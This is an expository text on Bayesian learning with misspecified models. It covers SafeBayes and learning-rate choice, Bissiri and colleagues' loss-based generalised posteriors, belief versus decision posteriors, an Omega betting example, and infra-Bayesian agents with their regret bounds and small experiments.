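1. List some candidate values of η. Grünwald and van Ommen use 25 values between 1 and 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For each candidate, go through the data in order, and before each new point compute the generalised posterior from the earlier points.
3. Find every model's log loss on the new point, and average these losses using the posterior weights.
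4. Add up the averages over all points, choose the η with the smallest total, and use it to compute the generalised posterior from all the data.

The third step averages losses, whereas the predictive mixture averages forecasts and then incurs a single loss. In the rainy town, an equal mix of "wet" and "dry" has an expected log loss of 0.97 bits a day, which beats the 1.09 bits of "dry", the better hypothesis. The average of the two hypotheses' own losses is 1.10 bits. By this score, a posterior gets no credit for bad models whose errors cancel out. Its expected score is good only if most of its weight is on models that are good individually. (A second version of SafeBayes scores the single model whose parameters are the posterior averages.)

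A Bayesian would more naturally choose η by empirical Bayes, picking the value that gives the observed data the highest probability under the mixture. This minimises the mixture's total log loss, so it favours hypercompression and tends to select an η close to 1, where the posterior is at its worst. Empirical Bayes did very badly when Grünwald and van Ommen tested it in a version of the experiment that always includes all 50 covariates and shrinks their coefficients towards zero. Putting a prior on η gave essentially the same results.

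SafeBayes did well on the same data. In the main experiment it usually chose an η of about 0.4 by the hundredth point, and the posterior quickly settled on four covariates. SafeBayes needed about twice as many points as in the comparison without easy points, which is reasonable because half the points carry little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

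The theory behind SafeBayes is less complete. Grünwald's 2012 proof assumes that the likelihood ratio between any two models is bounded, which is false for Gaussian noise. The proof also covers only the average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, not the latest posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that neither restriction is necessary but have not proved it. The η that SafeBayes chooses also depends on the order of the data, even when that order is meaningless.

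### What the example can support

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their experiment "evilly". If the easy points are slightly scattered instead of exactly at zero, the same failure occurs on a smaller scale. One standard prior performs well when half the points are easy, but fails dramatically when slightly more than half are. Fixing the noise variance well above 1/40 also helps. Non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model, including several forms of cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data, so the difficulty isn't limited to Bayesian methods.

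The natural Bayesian reply is to use a model that allows for uneven noise. Van Ommen concedes that anyone who looked at these data would probably do so, but argues that bad misspecification may be harder to spot in real data. The reply is sound advice for a statistician who can see what is wrong, but it does not help a learner that has no better model available, the situation Demski and Garrabrant worry about.

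Rianne de Heide's 2016 master's thesis, *The Safe-Bayesian Lasso*, compares SafeBayes with ordinary Bayes on real data, using regressions on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and on air pollution in London. The noise in both data sets appears uneven, and SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen describe these results as preliminary.

*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (Labarthe, 2026) applied a similar method to networks, using models that place each member in a space and make links more likely between members who are close together. The method selected an η below 1 on all six real networks. For models in ordinary flat space, it reduced log loss by an average of 15.6% and squared error by 11.6%. The published algorithm scores the averaged forecast rather than the average of the individual losses. Hypercompression would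 push that score towards η = 1, so the results show that a lower learning rate can improve predictions, but not that hypercompression was the problem. Some of the computations also failed to converge properly.

Even the best η cannot make up for a prior that puts too little weight near the closest model, and it does not help if the closest model is the wrong target. For example, minimising the average absolute error requires the median of Y, but the bell-curve model leads to the mean. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest using a different loss in such cases, but they know of no general way to make one posterior serve several unrelated purposes. When the goal is to understand the data, they regard a low η mainly as a sign that the model needs revising.

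### Which η, and whether it matters

Other methods choose η to give credible intervals the right width. For a model with one parameter, raising the likelihood to the power η divides the posterior variance by about η. The width is therefore right when η = V/D, with V and D as in the earlier variance formulas. In the earlier example, where the model assumes a variance of 1 and the data have a variance of 4, η should be 1/4. If the data have a variance of 1/4, η should be 4, which SafeBayes cannot select because its candidates stop at 1. With several parameters, a single η generally cannot correct every interval.

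*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares SafeBayes with three of these alternatives. A method by Syring and Martin was the most reliable at producing intervals with the stated coverage. It resamples the data many times and adjusts η until the intervals cover the original estimate at the desired rate. In some examples, the misspecification was too severe for any of the methods. Syring and Martin assume that the posterior concentrates in the right place for every fixed η. Grünwald and van Ommen object to this assumption, which their own experiment calls into question.

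Two papers from June 2026 continue this work. In *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, Onizuka (2026) derives a formula for the learning rate η that needs no resampling. For one parameter, it reduces to V/D. For several parameters, one version never gives a larger η than an established formula, so its intervals are less likely to be too narrow.

In *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, Le (2026) examines a proposal to choose the smallest η at which data simulated from the fitted model look enough like the real data. In linear regression with bell-curve noise of unknown variance and a standard uninformative prior, this check's result does not depend on the data. The method usually returns the smallest candidate η. In Le's simulations, its 90% prediction intervals covered 97 to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from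 ordinary Bayes.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that if the posterior concentrates on the closest model at every η in a fixed positive range, the forecasts for all those values eventually become practically identical, whether or not the model is true. This is compatible with the regression experiment, where the posterior takes a long time to concentrate on the closest model. The learning rate can make a large difference while bad models still hold most of the posterior weight, but very little once the posterior has concentrated. From then on, the forecasts are only as well calibrated as the closest model, and McLatchie and colleagues point out that changing η cannot correct its errors.

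## Updating on a loss, and acting on the result

Whatever the learning rate, the target is still the closest model, so someone who wants a median, for instance, needs a different update. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive one that accepts almost any loss and doesn't require a true model. (The journal version appeared in 2016.)

When updating on a loss, the target is the value of θ with the lowest expected loss under the real distribution of the data. For absolute loss, |θ − x|, this is the median. For squared loss it is the mean, and for log loss it is the model closest to the real distribution. This target can exist even if every model is false, so a learner who knows they are all wrong can still interpret a prior over models as beliefs about which one has the lowest expected loss.

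### A trade-off between loss and prior

Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 9, and the only candidates for θ are 2 and 4, each with a prior probability of 1/2. The total absolute loss is 8 for θ = 2 (1 + 0 + 7) and 10 for θ = 4 (3 + 2 + 5).

Bissiri and colleagues treat the posterior as something the learner chooses. She picks the distribution ν over candidates that minimises

(average total loss under ν) + KL(ν, π),

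where π is the prior. The KL divergence, here in natural logarithms, is a charge for moving away from the prior. If she keeps the prior, she pays 9 + 0 = 9. If she puts everything on the candidate 2, she pays 8 + 0.69 = 8.69. The best choice is to give 2 a probability of 0.88, which costs 8.24 + 0.33 = 8.57.

In general the solution is

posterior weight of θ ∝ π(θ) · exp(−total loss of θ),

which is the generalised posterior with η = 1. In the example the odds in favour of 2 are e², or 7.4 to 1. If the loss is log loss, exp(−loss) is the likelihood and the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

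The penalty has to be a KL divergence because Bissiri and colleagues require that updating on two pieces of data in sequence give the same result as updating on both at once. They prove that, within a broad family of measures called g-divergences, only KL meets this requirement. The chi-squared divergence, which is also in the family, fails it. Its penalty for moving the probability of the candidate 2 from p to q is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). A learner who uses this penalty and updates on the observation 1 and then on the observation 2 moves from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.94. If she updates on both together, she moves straight to 1, and no later data can change her mind.

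Jewson regards this account as the "clearest, and most coherent definition" of what it means to do a Bayesian analysis with a wrong model. He adds that the posterior is valid only if one agrees that posteriors should be judged by the sum of expected loss and KL divergence. Requiring one update to give the same result as two successive updates on the same data does not establish that this is the right criterion. Bissiri and colleagues also assume that the new beliefs depend only on the old ones and the loss, an assumption they call "obvious".

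### The scale of a loss

With squared loss, the totals are 50 for the candidate 2 and 38 for the candidate 4, so the same data favour 4 by e¹², or about 160,000 to 1. The two results are compatible because the median of the data, 2, minimises total absolute loss, while the mean, 4, minimises total squared loss. The choice of loss also determines how much an outlier matters. If the last observation were 900 instead of 9, the odds under absolute loss would still be 7.4 to 1 in favour of 2, while squared loss would favour 4 even more strongly.

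How confident the learner becomes is harder to defend than which candidate it favours. If the data are lengths, switching from metres to centimetres makes every absolute loss a hundred times as large. The odds in favour of 2 metres, which were 7.4 to 1, become an 87-digit number to 1. The best candidate is the same, but changing units has made a fairly confident learner practically certain. Ordinary Bayes avoids this because the probabilities a model assigns to all possible data must add up to one, which fixes the scale of log loss.

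Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer several ways to choose the multiplier η, without recommending one over the others. One, worked out for squared loss and a bell-curve prior, sets η to 1 divided by twice the sample variance. In the example, η would be 1/38, which would reduce the odds for 4 from 160,000:1 to about 1.4:1. Jewson warns that the framework itself does not guarantee that the resulting uncertainty means anything.

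### Whether the result is still a belief

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) distinguishes two things a generalised posterior might be. A belief posterior is a conditional belief about the world, derived from a joint probability model of the parameters and the data. A decision posterior is a randomised decision rule that someone chooses after seeing the data. If the learner's posterior is a decision posterior, the 0.88 in the example is the probability that her randomised choice would be 2, and it need not express how sure she is of anything.

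They prove that a generalised posterior is a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. Absolute loss for a location parameter meets this condition. The integral of exp(−η|x − θ|) over all x is 2/η for every θ, so dividing by 2/η gives a proper likelihood, that of a Laplace distribution centred on θ. The odds of 7.4 to 1 are therefore those of a Bayesian who believes that the data have a Laplace distribution. A learner who only wanted the median may not believe this, so meeting the condition shows only that some Bayesian could hold this posterior as a belief.

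McAlinn and Takanashi's example of a failure uses the loss Σ yᵢ²/(2σ²) to estimate the spread σ of data y₁, …, yₙ around zero. The log loss of a bell curve has an additional term, n log σ, which penalises wide curves. Without it, a larger σ has a lower loss unless the data are all zero. The sum of exp(−η · loss) over all possible data therefore grows with σ, and no factor that depends only on the data can make it equal one for every σ.

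Some sensible losses fail too, so a defender of the framework can't answer the objection just by ruling out losses with no best value. Tukey's loss, which statisticians use to resist outliers, counts all errors above a certain size as equally bad. The exponential of minus this loss therefore never falls towards zero, and it adds up to infinity over all possible observations. If θ can be any number, multiplying by a factor that depends only on the data can't turn this exponential into a probability density for every θ.

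The theorem requires the probabilities of the possible observations to add up to exactly one. Grünwald and van Ommen relaxed this requirement when they reinterpreted a lowered learning rate, by assigning the missing probability to an outcome that never occurs. Any loss that is never negative can then be treated as part of a Bayesian model. The corresponding Bayesian believes that each observation comes from the same fixed distribution and then vanishes with probability 1 − exp(−η · loss). It is hard to imagine anyone believing this about real data, so the distinction between beliefs and decisions still holds in practice.

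A decision posterior does not support Bayes factors, which compare two models by the probabilities they assigned to the data. The analogous quantity for a generalised posterior is the average of exp(−η · loss) under the prior. In the example with absolute loss, this average is 0.0002. If the learner subtracts 8 from both losses to keep the numbers manageable, the posterior stays the same but the average becomes 0.57. Two analysts with identical posteriors can therefore report very different evidence for one model over another. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend instead comparing models by how well they predict.

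Bissiri and colleagues report "general Bayes Factors" in a study of whether genetic markers are linked to the survival of 918 colon cancer patients. Each is the prior-weighted average of exp(−loss) over the possible sizes of a marker's effect, divided by exp(−loss) for no effect. The objection about added constants does not apply, because the numerator and denominator use the same loss and the constant cancels, but these Bayes factors still depend on η.

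A decision posterior of 0.88 also gives no reason to accept a bet at slightly better than the corresponding odds, although someone with a belief posterior of 0.88 should accept it.

Bissiri and colleagues nevertheless call their procedure a "valid update of beliefs". They argue that one distribution represents beliefs about θ better than another if its expected loss under the true distribution of the data is lower. But the distribution that does best by this standard puts all its weight on the best θ, so the standard doesn't reward a learner for being 88% sure of things that are true 88% of the time. McAlinn and Takanashi similarly point out that a learner who only minimised expected loss would put all the weight on one value of θ. The posterior is spread out only because of the penalty for moving away from π. They interpret π as a default rule, not a prior belief. Their reading is more convincing,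 since a change of units can also move the posterior from 0.88 to near certainty, except when the learner believes the likelihood behind the loss.

### A bet that costs Bob money

A decision posterior scores candidates on data already observed and contains no information about how the world would respond to a different action. It might still be a good basis for action, but *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to show how lacking this kind of information can hurt an ordinary Bayesian.

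Omega, the powerful predictor from the discussion of irreflexivity, has two yes-or-no questions. The answer to each is yes with 50% probability, independently of the other. Omega asks Bob one of them, and he may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.

Bob assumes that his bet does not affect the truth. Whatever joint distribution he has over the answers and Omega's choice of question, once he hears the question he must give either yes or no a probability of at least 1/2. He expects to earn at least five cents on average by betting on the more likely answer, so he bets.

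But Omega knows the true answers and can predict how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong, so his expected payoff is

1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, which usually means a set of bets that seem fair but together guarantee a loss. Bob, however, loses only on average. He could avoid the loss and remain a Bayesian by including the hypothesis that Omega's choice of question depends on how he plans to bet. That hypothesis is true and easy to state, and it does not require his bets to change the answers. The example therefore counts against Bayesians who leave out such dependence, as an agent may often do when it is among predictors more complex than itself.

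### Judging a set by its worst case

Infra-Bayesian agents use sets of probability distributions as hypotheses. In the bet, Ingrid's hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions. It contains every joint distribution in which the two answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, with no restriction on how Omega chooses the question. She values each plan by its lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set.

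If she plans to say yes to both questions, her expected payoff is −$0.475 under the worst distribution, in which Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever one exists. Every other fixed plan that includes a bet also loses money on average under some distribution. Declining pays zero under every distribution, so she declines.

The example leaves out randomised plans. If Ingrid could toss a coin that Omega cannot predict and let it decide her bet, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would gain five cents a bet on average. Her caution would also make her decline a profitable bet if Omega chose its questions at random.

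A credal set can be true without describing the world completely. In the rainy town, the set of all chances of rain from 0.4 to 0.8 contains the true chance, 0.6, even though neither "wet" nor "dry" is right. The set would still be true if the chance of rain varied from day to day within that range.

Infra-Bayesian agents can also have a prior over many sets of distributions and learn which sets fit. Updating is more complicated than applying Bayes' rule to each distribution, because the worst case after an observation may differ from the worst case that the original plan guarded against. The infra-Bayesian rule therefore adds the expected reward from the possibilities that the observation ruled out to the value of the remaining ones, so a plan that was best beforehand remains best afterwards.

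### Theorems and small experiments

The main theoretical results are about regret, the difference between what an agent earns and a benchmark. In Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of distributions over observations. In each round, the distribution can be any member of the set for the agent's action, and can depend on everything the agent has done so far. The benchmark is the highest average reward that a true hypothesis guarantees.

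Appel and Kosoy prove that, for two classes of problem, total regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks to zero. One class is reinforcement learning in repeated episodes with finitely many states and actions, where the best earlier bound grew like the number of episodes to the power 2/3. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can match the square-root rate.

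The algorithm forms its forecasts by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts are far from it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts are too optimistic about rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep profiting reliably, because its wealth would eventually exceed that total. For a finite class of hypotheses, the bound on total inaccuracy grows with the logarithm of their number, much like the loss bound for a Bayesian mixture.

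Incomplete hypotheses could help the seller who cycles between two prices, since both of her hypotheses are false. The incomplete hypothesis "about 10 sales a day at $1, and any number at $2" is true and guarantees her about $10 a day if she charges $1. A learner with low regret against this hypothesis would average nearly $10 a day in the long run. A model that assigns a single probability distribution to each price cannot leave the sales at $2 unspecified.

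In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on three problems.

In the first, the agent chooses between two slot machine arms. One pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The agent always picks the arm with the higher minimum, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. Some Bayesians would pick the other arm and risk getting 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who spreads her prior evenly over the allowed probabilities would pick the same arm as the infra-Bayesian.

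The second is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to take only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent did this. It was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment tests its decision rule but not its ability to learn.

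In the third, one of two arms gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse case rather than assigning a probability to being in a risky world. The figures below are for Bayesian agents that always pick the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
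|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a bad prior causes, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about a hundred times that of a Bayesian with a good prior. Even the bad prior gives risky worlds a probability of 1%, so the Bayesian's hypotheses include the truth. The experiment therefore shows the harm a badly weighted prior can do, but provides little evidence about a misspecified one. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it does not satisfy the kind of bound that Appel and Kosoy prove.

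### What each replacement assumes

The two replacements for Bayes' rule give up different assumptions. The generalised posterior doesn't need a true hypothesis. For any data, its average total loss on the observations so far exceeds that of any candidate θ by at most −log π(θ)/η, with natural logarithms. In the example with absolute loss, the excess over the candidate 2 is 0.24 and the bound is 0.69. But the bound covers only past data. To learn which candidate will do best in future, the learner needs data that settle into a stable pattern, and Bissiri and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution. Their result doesn't cover data that respond to the learner's actions.

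Infra-Bayesianism allows the environment to be unstable and even hostile, and its guarantee is about reward. It still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which the environment always stays within the set described by at least one hypothesis. If every set is too narrow for this, Appel and Kosoy's bounds no longer apply.

In the discussion under *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, its author, David Matolcsi, says he suspects that an infra-Bayesian agent would also need unfeasibly detailed hypotheses to work well, despite the weaker requirement. He also finds the worst-case rule unnecessarily pessimistic.

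He worries first that the guarantee may not be useful, since a true hypothesis is easy to find. The set of all distributions is always true but guarantees only the lowest possible reward. In the two-armed experiment, the bounds guarantee a reward of 0.4 even if the chosen arm could yield 0.8. Narrower sets guarantee more but are more likely to be false. Appel and Kosoy's theorems bound how far an agent falls short of the best guarantee among its true hypotheses, but they do not show that hypotheses simple enough for an agent to use would guarantee much in the real world.
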